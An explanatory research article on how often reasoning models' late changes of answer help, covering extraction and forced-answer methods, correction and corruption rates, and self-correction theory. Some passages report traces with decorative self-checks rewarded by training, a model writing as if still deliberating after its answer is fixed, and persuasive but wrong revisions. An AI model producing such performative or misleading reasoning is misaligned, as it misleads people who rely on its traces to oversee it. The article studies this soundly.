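# Late changes of answer in AI reasoning traces: how often they help, and what that says about changes of preference

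## What is a late change of answer, and why check it against known answers?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Sometimes it reaches one answer, keeps writing, and ends with a different one. This is a late change of answer. On a maths problem, anyone with the answer key can check whether the change helped. But some questions have no key, such as which of two options the model prefers, and a late change is much harder to interpret there. It is an open question whether we can use measurements from problems with known answers to judge how far to trust a late change of preference.

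Take the problem of how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both. An invented piece of working, far shorter than most real ones, might go like this:

> There are 20 multiples of 3 up to 60, and 12 multiples of 5. The 4 multiples of 15 are in both groups, so I subtract them: 20 + 12 − 4 = 28. The answer is 28. Wait, the question says "but not of both". Subtracting 4 only stops me counting the multiples of 15 twice, and I shouldn't count them at all. So I take away 8: 20 + 12 − 8 = 24. The answer is 24.

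All of this is the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer (many researchers call it a chain of thought). The numbers 28 and 24 are *candidate answers*, meaning answers to the question that appear in the trace before the final one. 20 is not a candidate answer, because the question didn't ask for the multiples of 3. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight reasoning models on maths problems, makes the same distinction. It counts a line of the trace as a candidate answer if the line gives the quantity the question asks for, or leaves only a trivial step to reach it.

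In a *late change*, such as the move from 28 to 24, the model replaces a candidate answer with a different one later in the same trace. The change is "late" only because it follows an earlier answer, so it can come halfway through the trace or in its last line.

The word "wait" is a reconsideration cue, a word or phrase that signals a second look, which may not change anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts such passages into "rethink", where the model revises its strategy or restates the problem, and "recheck", where it verifies a result it already has. A model that listed the multiples one by one and got 28 again would have rechecked without a late change. A change of strategy also differs from a late change of answer, because it can happen before the trace contains any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) look for changes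 of strategy, where a model drops one approach and takes up another.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the term "reasoning trace" because it invites people to treat the text as showing how the model got its answer. They prefer "intermediate tokens", tokens being the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides some evidence for their view. It uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates a model's answer from its internal activity. On one question about a history term, the probe gave over 90% confidence to option B before the model had written any working, yet the model went on to write as if it were still solving the problem. So a candidate answer is only what the text states at that point, and it may lag behind the answer the model would have given if stopped there. Researchers can test for this by cutting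 the trace short and making the model answer.

A *checkable task* is a task whose answer a person or program can score against a key, a proof checker or tests. School and competition maths is the usual case. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro add cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions plans for controlling a network, which a simulator can check against limits on delay. A *preference task* asks which option the model favours and has no answer key. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) show a model two statements and make it choose one, 20 times per pair, with the order swapped in half of the trials. This lets them test whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

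### What a second look can do to an answer

With a key, a researcher can mark an earlier answer and a later answer and compare the marks. Four outcomes are possible: right to right, wrong to wrong, wrong to right and right to wrong. Kang and colleagues split wrong to wrong according to whether the answer stayed the same. For the problem above, where the key is 24, that gives:

| Earlier to later answer | Example | Late change? | Effect on the score |
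|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 24, then 24 again | No | None |
| Wrong to wrong, same answer | 28, then 28 again | No | None |
| Wrong to wrong, different answer | 32, then 28 | Yes | None |
| Wrong to right | 28, then 24 | Yes | Gain |
| Right to wrong | 24, then 28 | Yes | Loss |

The split matters because the two kinds of wrong-to-wrong case come from different behaviour. A model that repeats 28 has rechecked its answer and missed the mistake. A model gets 32 by adding 20 and 12 without accounting for the overlap, so moving from 32 to 28 fixes one mistake but leaves another, and the score doesn't reflect that progress.

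A loss can also come with a plausible reason. A model that starts with 24 might write that the standard formula for "this or that" subtracts the overlap only once, and change its answer to 28. This is true, but that formula doesn't apply to a question that says "but not of both". Someone who read the trace without the answer key might well find the change convincing.

Kang and colleagues call pairs in which the answer stays the same "confirmatory" and wrong-to-right pairs "corrective". On their maths problems, a right-to-right pair always gives the same answer twice, perhaps in another form (one half, then 0.5). In programming, two quite different programs can both pass the tests, so a right-to-right pair may hide a real rewrite.

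The count also depends on which two answers the researcher compares. If a trace runs 24, 28, 24, comparing each answer with the next, as Kang and colleagues do, gives one loss and one gain, while comparing the first answer with the last gives neither. Both counts are correct, but a study's results using one can't be substituted for results using the other.

### How training could teach checking, or only its wording

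Developers train reasoning models heavily on checkable tasks because a computer can mark the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts these "verifiable rewards" with an older method, in which people's preferences between responses are used to train a second model that sets the rewards. Training by reward to improve reasoning is now standard for all major general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

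DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one such procedure, which the company used for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares the final answer with the key or, for coding problems, compiles the submitted code and runs it on tests. A right answer earns a reward, and there is a further reward for laying out the working and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then converts the reward r of each attempt into an "advantage":

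A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the formatting reward is the same for all. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The same advantage applies to every word of an attempt, and the formula doesn't include whether the working was sound.

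This could well teach real checking. Attempts in which the model catches a slip should end in the right answer more often than attempts in which it doesn't, so over many questions the training favours checks that work. DeepSeek-AI interprets its results this way. It reports that the model came to verify its work and explore alternative approaches without being taught to, and that the word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training. OpenAI similarly writes in the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a release) that its models learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

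But the same arithmetic can reward an empty phrase. A model might get 24 at once, write "wait, let me double-check", repeat 24 and stop. The phrase then gets the same full advantage as the rest of the attempt. If such phrases appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, training will make them more common even though they didn't help produce the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that this kind of training comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness", and they warn against taking an "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden realisation, as it would be in a person. They object to reading intermediate text as a record of thought, but they don't dispute that models do better when they write it first.

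The best-known example of a model reconsidering its work is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which prints a trace of the model solving an equation with nested square roots. After some algebra, the model writes "wait" three times, calls this an "aha moment" and starts over from the original equation. The printed passage gives no answer before or after the interruption, so a reader cannot tell whether starting over helped.

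Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested directly whether a model's self-checks affect its answer. They made small changes to the numbers in the steps before a self-check, left the correct self-check in place, and had the model answer from the altered text. In one example the model follows the check and recovers the right answer, but in another it ignores the check and gives a wrong answer. They call steps that barely affect the answer "decorative", and this includes some of the self-checks they examined. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) treats "superficial self-reflection" as a fault to train away, and its method explicitly trains the model to verify its own solutions as well as to solve the problem.

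Reasoning traces contain both real checks and decorative ones, and the two can use the same words. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted "wait" as a signal of deliberation. On a task with a known answer, a researcher can grade the answers before and after the "wait" instead of relying on that interpretation.

### When there is no key

A model can also change its answer late when it is making a choice instead of solving a maths problem. Suppose it reads about two projects and has to say which one it would rather see funded. Project A is a clinic that would treat 300 patients a year, and Project B would dig wells for 2,000 people. For most of the trace the model favours A, because the benefit to each patient is large and fairly certain. Near the end it writes "wait" and chooses B.

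Perhaps the model switched because it noticed a point in the question that it had missed, such as the clinic's lease running out after a year. Or perhaps the closing lines add nothing new. They repeat the same points in a different order, give the wells a few more sentences than before, and stop at B. That would be drift, a move from one option to another with no new consideration behind it. Writing out the reasoning may itself be a cause of drift, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) suggests that reasoning traces may add path dependence, where earlier steps steer later ones, or rationalise a bias towards an option's position in the prompt.

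There is no answer key for the choice between A and B. Even the discovery about the lease doesn't prove that the switch was good, because the model could give the lease too much weight, just as a true remark about a formula could lead a model to change its answer from 24 to 28. Readers will probably find the switch thoughtful if they already prefer wells and see it as wavering if they prefer clinics.

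A model asked which of its two answers is better may choose the later one even when the earlier one is right. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) tested this on tasks whose answers could be checked. It took cases where an answer from partway through the reasoning differed from the final one, and had the model choose between them without being told which was which, with the order balanced. The model chose the later answer much more often, including when the earlier one was right. The test used only one small model, Qwen3-8B, and two sets of questions. The earlier answers were also taken from points where the model was already confident, and the trace may not have contained a candidate answer at those points. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's final answer as its best one merely because the model picks it when asked.

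Researchers could therefore measure how often late changes help on tasks with known answers, and use the result to judge late changes on questions that have none. A researcher would collect traces on maths, code and other checkable tasks, find the late changes, mark the answers before and after each one, and compare the number of gains (wrong to right) with the number of losses (right to wrong). If gains far outnumbered losses, the switch to B would deserve some extra trust simply because B is the model's later view. If the two roughly balanced, the switch wouldn't count for or against B. If losses were more common, a late switch would be a reason to go back to A, or at least to ask again.

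The measurement could separate kinds of change instead of giving a single overall figure. Changes that point to a definite mistake, as the invented trace does when it returns to the words "but not of both", may be right more often than changes that follow a bare "wait". We could then trust the switch from A to B as much as the changes it most resembles, which would mean trusting it more if the lease prompted it than if nothing in particular did.

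Similarly, a laboratory tests a balance on known weights before weighing an unknown sample. The balance works the same way on both, but we can only assume that a language model works the same way on tasks with and without an answer key. Developers reward the two kinds of task differently. For general requests without a key, for example, DeepSeek-AI trained its later model, DeepSeek-R1, partly with a reward model built from 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had compared.

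## How are changes of answer found in a trace and scored?

Researchers look for changes of answer in three main ways. They can extract the answers stated in the trace, cut the trace at many points and force the model to answer at each one, or search for phrases such as "wait" and check whether the model then changed its approach. These methods can give different results for the same trace. In the problem about multiples of 3 or 5, the trace gives 28 and then 24, so extracting the stated answers finds one change. Forced answering finds none if the model would have answered 24 at every cut. A search for changes of approach may also find none, because the model keeps its method and only corrects a subtraction.

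### Extracting the answers that a trace states

Kang and colleagues number the lines of a trace and give it to a second language model along with the problem. They instruct this model to list every line that gives a candidate answer. It may finish a trivial step, such as reducing a fraction or adding m and n when the problem asks for m + n, but it must not solve the problem or judge whether a value is right. A separate program then compares each listed value with the answer key by fixed rules.

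Four people checked 426 candidate answers that the second model had found in 100 traces, and they accepted 94% of them. They saw only the lines the model had picked, so the check measures how often a listed candidate is genuine but not how many candidates the model missed. Kang and colleagues also tried two different models and two sets of instructions for finding candidates. The first candidate appeared at similar points in the traces each time, which suggests that the choice of model and instructions matters little, although all the versions could be missing the same lines.

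The 6% of doubtful candidates may matter more than it seems, because corrections are rare. For most models, under 2% of successive pairs went from wrong to right. Suppose the second model mistakes 20, the number of multiples of 3, for an answer to the whole question. A trace with candidates 20, 24, 24 would then seem to contain a correction, although the reasoning model never gave a wrong answer. False candidates early in a trace would therefore make late changes look more helpful than they are.

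The method also records every restatement of an answer, so the share of pairs that are changes depends on how often a model repeats itself. On Math500, a fairly easy set of maths problems, Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 2.5. If every trace contained exactly one change, changes would make up about 12% of the pairs for Magistral-Small and 68% for the DeepSeek model. The share of traces that contain a change compares models more fairly.

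Tentative answers count as much as firm ones. The guidance for the human checkers gives "So the answer is 5?" as an example of a valid candidate. The method misses any change that the model doesn't write down. If an answer appears only in the last line of a trace, there are no pairs to score.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Forced answering can also cover parts of a trace that state no answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split each trace into sentences and cut it after each one. At every cut they add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening characters of an answer, so that the model only has to fill in the rest. On multiple-choice questions they record the option the model gives the highest probability, and on maths problems they record the most probable next token.

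This produces a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ. The model gives A₀ before any working and Aₙ after the whole trace. Datta and colleagues count a switch wherever two neighbouring answers differ, and they define the index of the last switch as:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is −1. After the last switch, the forced answer stays the same to the end of the trace, so the model could have stopped at that switch and given the same answer.

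Datta and colleagues used four kinds of task: 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 maths problems with short numerical answers, 1,000 questions for which the model had to write a search query, and 1,000 requests for which it had to choose a tool from a list. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. Because search queries can vary in wording, they counted two queries as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.9. The model also writes each query with some randomness, so two queries may differ even if the sentence between them had no effect.

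These counts measure whether an answer changed, but not whether it improved. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, add a score. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and compare the model's answer before any working with its answer after the full trace. Each question then counts as right both times, wrong both times, gained (wrong, then right) or lost (right, then wrong). Cutting at tenths takes much less computation than cutting after every sentence, since a trace of 200 sentences needs 11 forced answers instead of 201. But it misses any change that reverses before the next cut.

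A change from A₀ often isn't a late change in the sense used here. A model might guess 30 before any working, then reach 24 and keep it. Forced answering counts this as a switch, although 24 is the only answer in the trace. This probably happens a lot in maths. When Datta and colleagues stopped the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, before any working, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on maths problems. Many of the switches on maths must therefore be moves from a poor guess to a calculated answer, which aren't evidence that reconsidering an answer helps.

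Datta and colleagues mainly wanted to save tokens. They trained a probe to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the current forced answer already matched the final one, and they stopped the trace when the probe's confidence score was high enough. For Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 4.5 points. So the model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer will change again.

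### Smoothing out brief flips

Forced answers often change and then soon change back. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip if the model returns to its earlier answer within three steps. They found an average of about three transient flips per trace across multiple-choice and maths questions. There were 1.0 to 2.3 per trace on multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and 3.4 to 5.8 on maths.

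They filter out these flips with a rule they call "hold-for-k". A new answer counts only after the model has given it for k steps in a row, and until then the last accepted answer stands. The table applies the rule with k = 3 to an invented sequence for the counting problem, where the key is 24, and treats the first answer as already accepted.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
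| Forced answer | 28 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Smoothed answer | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

The raw sequence has three switches: a gain at step 4, a loss at step 5 and another gain at step 7. The smoothed sequence has a single gain, at step 9. Both sequences have a net gain of one, because smoothing removed one gain and one loss. But smoothing changed the ratio of gains to losses from 2:1 to 1:0, so a study that reports this ratio has to state whether it smoothed the answers first.

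Smoothing also dates the change two steps late, because the rule accepts 24 only at the third 24 in a row. With k = 5 it would never accept 24, because the model gives that answer at most four times in a row. The smoothed sequence would stay at 28 even though the model's final answer is 24. So smoothing can delete changes near the end of a trace, which may be the ones a researcher wants to study.

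For Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues' figures come out as follows:

| Task | Traces with a change, raw | Traces with a change, smoothed | Switches per trace, raw | Switches per trace, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Maths | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool choice | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Smoothing removes most of the switches on maths and multiple-choice questions but has a much smaller effect on the share of traces with any change. The difference is even larger on problems from the 2026 AIME, a hard school maths competition, where smoothing cut the average number of switches from 14.3 to 2.1 and left the share of traces with a change at 73%.

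Datta and colleagues' headline result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over the datasets. They don't say whether this is before or after smoothing. Weighting each task by its number of queries gives 37% before smoothing and 31% after, so the 32% is probably a smoothed figure. They also report that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last switch. This figure looks smoothed too, since the unweighted average over the four tasks is 756 tokens after smoothing and 549 before.

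The 32% also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, and excluding that task would raise the smoothed average to 43%. For maths alone the figure is 76.5%, which includes every move away from an initial guess. None of these figures is a good general estimate of how often reasoning models change their minds.

### What can go wrong with a forced answer

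A forced answer is what the model produces when a researcher interrupts the trace. The interruption can affect the result, so the forced answer may not be what the model "believed" at that point.

Ballon and colleagues tested whether the wording of the interruption matters. They first told the Qwen3 models that the user had limited time and that they had to answer now, then added the marker that ends the reasoning. They repeated the test with the marker alone and got similar results.

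Formatting inside the trace caused more trouble. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B used the boxed format in which models usually present a final maths answer. This pushed the forced answer towards option A, and the model's accuracy dropped between the cut at 90% of the trace and the cut at the end. Much of that drop came from the formatting, so treating every forced answer as the model's real answer would overstate how often it changed late from a right answer to a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues spotted the problem partly because they also recorded how much probability the model gave to tokens that weren't answer letters.

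Another test measured whether forced answers depend on the content of the trace. Giving a model its own full trace raised its accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over answering without one. The same number of random tokens made little difference. A trace from a different question had effects ranging from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 18. So forced answers depend on the trace's content, but irrelevant text can also make them less accurate.

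Another problem is that the model may keep reasoning after the end marker is inserted. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker partway through the traces of four models and let them write their answers freely. Sometimes a model kept reasoning, often with more uses of "wait", and later produced an end marker of its own. Averaged over five sets of questions, this happened in 1–3% of cases for two of the models and in 16–34% for the other two. Size doesn't explain the difference, since each pair included a 14-billion-parameter model.

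The problem was worst for early cuts. Koh and colleagues examined one of the badly affected models on a set of maths problems. It resumed its reasoning about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than 90% of the working, but never when it had ended the trace itself. This matters because early cuts supply the "before" answer in a before-and-after comparison.

The extra working seems to improve the answers. Koh and colleagues increased the same model's attention to the inserted marker, and it then usually stopped properly. On the 99 maths problems where it had previously kept working, its accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. A study that lets a model write freely after the cut could therefore record an early answer that depends on later reasoning, and so underestimate how much the rest of the trace helped.

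Datta and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Except on search queries, they supply the start of the answer and read only the next token, so the model can't reason further before answering. But the model also can't indicate that it hasn't reached an answer yet. Even after one sentence of working, it has to name an option, and the sequence records a near-random choice the same way as a considered one. Some of the brief flips may only reflect these near-random choices.

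Reading only one token of an answer can also hide changes on maths problems. Datta and colleagues kept only problems whose right answer is one token long, but a wrong answer along the way may be longer. If the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, 24 and 28 are both recorded as 2, so a change from one to the other isn't detected.

Forced answers are more reliable just after the trace has stated an answer. In preparing training data, Kang and colleagues cut traces right after a candidate answer and had the model finish from there. It gave a different answer in under 0.5% of cases. They had selected traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times, so the model's answers were unusually stable in these cases. Still, the result suggests that forced answering and extraction mostly agree where both apply, and that forced answers taken between stated answers need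 more caution.

### Searching for "wait" and asking a judge

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro look for changes of strategy in two stages. A filter first searches the trace for reconsideration cues such as "wait" or "actually". If it finds one, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reads the trace and judges against a fixed set of criteria whether the model really abandoned one approach for another. A trace counts as having no shift if it contains no cue, or if GPT-4o gives an unusable or unsure verdict.

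This method needs no extra runs of the model under study, so it suits very large samples, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied it to more than a million traces. On maths problems, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with the majority view of human labellers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

The filter misses any change that the model makes without a cue, and the rule for doubtful cases lowers the count further. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this and add that some of the shifts they count may be superficial hedging. A model can also change its strategy without changing its answer, or the reverse, so the number of shifts doesn't measure the number of late changes of answer.

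d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also score shifts differently, mainly by comparing how often traces with and without a shift end in the right answer. But models may change strategy mostly when an attempt is already going badly, and then traces with a shift would do worse even if the shift helped. In some analyses they compare attempts at the same problem, which controls for differences in difficulty between problems but not for how well each attempt was going before the shift.

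They also define a formal "Aha!" moment more strictly, using versions of the model saved during training. All earlier versions must have mostly failed the problem and rarely shifted strategy on it, and the current version must do better in traces with a shift than on average. This rules out many trivial cases, but it still compares groups of traces, not the answers before and after a change within one trace. To measure gains and losses, a researcher could use the cues to find promising traces, then extract or force an answer before and after the cue.

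### When the answer key is wrong

Every score depends on the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Some come from the matching rule. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro standardise capital letters, spaces and punctuation, then require an exact match. Under such a rule, a model that rewrites ½ as 0.5 could appear to change from a right answer to a wrong one. In programming, a test may fail a correct program by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned. A test may also be too weak and pass a broken program, so that a real repair looks like a change from right to right.

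A few wrong answer keys hardly affect a model's measured accuracy, but they can badly distort a count of its changes. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, 20 of which have wrong keys, and its late changes produce 17 real gains and 4 real losses. If the wrong keys are unrelated to where the model changes its answer, they will affect fewer than one of the 21 changes on average, and the count will be about right.

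But wrong keys may well cluster where models change their answers. The person who wrote the key for the counting problem could have made the same slip as the model and put down 28. A model that starts with 28 and corrects it to 24 would then be marked as going from right to wrong. If this happens to 5 of the 17 real gains, the study reports 12 gains and 9 losses. The net gain shrinks from 13 problems to 3, even though 98% of the keys are correct. Ambiguous questions could have a similar effect, because they give both the model and the person writing the key a reason to hesitate between two answers.

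Because changes are rare, this problem takes fairly little work to fix. In the example, a researcher could confirm every reported gain and loss by checking only 21 problems by hand. This check would miss a real gain or loss if a bad key had marked both answers wrong, so the researcher should also look at changes from one answer marked wrong to another.

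## Which rates show whether changing the answer pays?

Late changes raise a model's score when they correct more answers than they make wrong. That depends on how often the model corrects a wrong answer, how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how many right and wrong answers it starts with.

Let *a* be the accuracy of the earlier answers. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong earlier answers that end up right, and the corruption rate *g* is the share of right earlier answers that end up wrong. Since a fraction 1 − a of the earlier answers are wrong, the model gains on (1 − a)c of all questions. It loses on ag of them. The net gain, or final accuracy minus earlier accuracy, is therefore:

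net gain = (1 − a)c − ag

Changing answers pays when this is above zero, which means:

c / g > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct earlier answers for each incorrect one. A model that starts at 75% accuracy has three correct answers for every incorrect one, so its correction rate must be more than three times its corruption rate. At 95% it must be more than 19 times as high. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives these two multipliers and notes that the net-gain formula holds exactly for any set of questions whose answers are marked before and after revision. The same rates may not hold on new questions. Reitich also points out that at 95% accuracy no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1 in 19, because fixing every incorrect answer would add only 5 percentage points.

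Suppose a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and corrupts 2% of its right ones. On 1,000 questions, the result depends on where it starts:

| | Earlier accuracy 70% | Earlier accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong at first | 300 | 50 |
| Gains (10% of the wrong answers) | 30 | 5 |
| Losses (2% of the right answers) | 14 | 19 |
| Final accuracy | 71.6% | 93.6% |
| Net gain | +1.6 points | −1.4 points |

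At these rates, changing answers raises accuracy when the model's earlier accuracy is below 83% and lowers it when the earlier accuracy is above 83%. The same tendency to second-guess can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, or help a model on hard questions and harm it on easy ones.

Accuracy can fall even when the correction rate is well above the corruption rate. Reitich had a small model, Llama 3.2, solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading a worked solution by another small model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones (27%). Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because it had started with about five times as many right answers as wrong ones. When Reitich swapped the roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (80%) and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones (6%), and its accuracy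 rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral's lower starting accuracy explains only part of the difference, because both of its rates were also much better than Llama's.

The 1,000-question example keeps the rates fixed as accuracy rises, but in real models they may change. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow errors weaker models make. If so, c would fall as a rises, and breaking even would be harder for a strong model than in the example. But strong models may also corrupt fewer answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to keep its first answer when told to review it.

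The corruption rate seems to matter most in practice. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) independently derived the same break-even condition and had several models revise their answers repeatedly. Revision lowered accuracy unless the corruption rate was below 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, but the newer GPT-5 lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it cut the corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several.

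### Three figures that are easy to confuse

Net gain is an average over all questions, including the many on which the model never changed its answer. It is useful to a developer deciding whether to let a model reconsider. Someone reading a single trace in which the answer changed needs to know how good such changes tend to be, and there are two ways to calculate this.

If the earlier model that starts at 70%, with its 30 gains and 14 losses, also makes 26 changes from one wrong answer to another, it has made 70 changes in all. Those 26 changes don't affect the score.

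| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | (30 − 14) / 1,000 | +1.6 points |
| Share of all changes that land on the right answer | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| Share of correctness-altering changes that are gains | 30 / 44 | 68% |

If all we know about a trace is that the answer changed, there is a 43% chance that the later answer is right, a 20% chance that the earlier one was, and a 37% chance that both are wrong. Most changes therefore end in a wrong answer, but the later answer is still the better choice of the two, because about two thirds of the changes that affect the score are improvements.

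On a question with only two options, a change from one wrong answer to another is impossible, so every change is a gain or a loss and the two shares are the same.

Net gain is positive exactly when more than half of the changes that affect correctness are gains, but neither figure determines the other. On 1,000 questions, a net gain of 1.6 points could come from 16 gains and no losses, or from 216 gains and 200 losses. Gains make up 100% of these changes in the first case and about 52% in the second.

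This share also depends on the starting accuracy. At 95% accuracy, with the same correction and corruption rates, only 5 of the 24 changes that affect correctness are gains, or 21%. So a researcher who finds that 68% of such changes help on one set of problems can't assume the same on an easier set, even if both rates stay the same.

The percentage for an event depends on the denominator. The 14 losses are 2% of the right earlier answers, 1.4% of all questions and 20% of all changes. The correction rate is the share of wrong earlier answers that the model corrects, so a model with a rate of 10% could still be right every time it changed an answer.

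When few marks change, gains can outnumber losses by chance. Liu and Meng check for this with McNemar's test, which compares gains with losses and ignores questions whose mark stayed the same. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur only about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many questions, the researcher would expect about 3 gains and 1 or 2 losses, too few to rule out chance.

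### What happens when a model keeps revising

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the accounting to repeated revision. Their measures are the correction rate and one minus the corruption rate. If aₜ is the accuracy after round t, then each round keeps a share 1 − g of the right answers and adds a share c of the wrong ones:

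aₜ = (1 − g)aₜ₋₁ + c(1 − aₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops moving when gains equal losses, that is, when (1 − a)c = ag. Solving for a gives the level that accuracy approaches:

a* = c / (c + g)

With c at 10% and g at 2%, this is 10/12, or 83%, the same figure as the turning point above. The starting accuracy drops out of the formula. It affects only the direction and length of the journey, because each round multiplies the remaining distance to a* by 1 − c − g, here 0.88:

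| Rounds of revision | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 83.3% |

If a model's accuracy starts above a*, it falls to that level, though Yang and colleagues call a* an upper bound. When they prompted Llama3-8B with "Are you sure?" on school maths problems, its accuracy fell towards a* round by round.

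Under the model, later changes are also less likely to help than earlier ones. If 70% of answers are right at the start, 68% of the first-round changes that affect correctness are gains. After ten rounds the share is down to 56%, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. The share approaches 50%, at which point each round would still correct about 17 answers in 1,000 and spoil about 17, leaving the score unchanged.

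To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. They tested some of the combinations of eight models and eight question sets, and the predictions fitted the measured accuracy well over five rounds. They also gave Llama3-8B starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged on the same value each time.

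These results depend on the model seeing only the question and its latest answer in each round. This makes it reasonable to treat every round alike, and the two rates did stay nearly constant for Llama3-8B. But averages can hide differences between questions. Suppose that 100 of the 300 wrong answers are slips that the model fixes 30% of the time, and that it can never fix the other 200. The first round corrects 30 answers, a rate of 10%. Of the remaining 270, only 70 are fixable, so the next round corrects 21, or 7.8%. Accuracy would then level off sooner than it would at a constant rate.

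Within a trace, everything the model has written so far can affect what it writes next. Once it has written that the counting problem asks for multiples of 3 or 5 "but not of both", it may be much less likely to return to 28 than a model shown only the answer 24. Or it may have repeated 28 so often that it no longer checks that answer. Two traces can therefore have the same current answer but different chances of changing it, and the formula doesn't account for that history. Yang and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain how accuracy changes in long reasoning traces.

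Reitich tested whether the rates of two successive steps can be chained. Mistral re-solved problems after reading Llama's solution, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Whether Mistral's answer was right was enough to predict the last step well on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, but 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. If extra text can more than triple the corruption rate, that rate may not stay constant in a trace that grows with every check.

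### From finished answers to changes within a trace

Researchers first measured these rates on finished answers. Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, prompted it to review its answer for problems, then asked the question again with the review attached. Earlier studies had reported large improvements from this kind of procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review.

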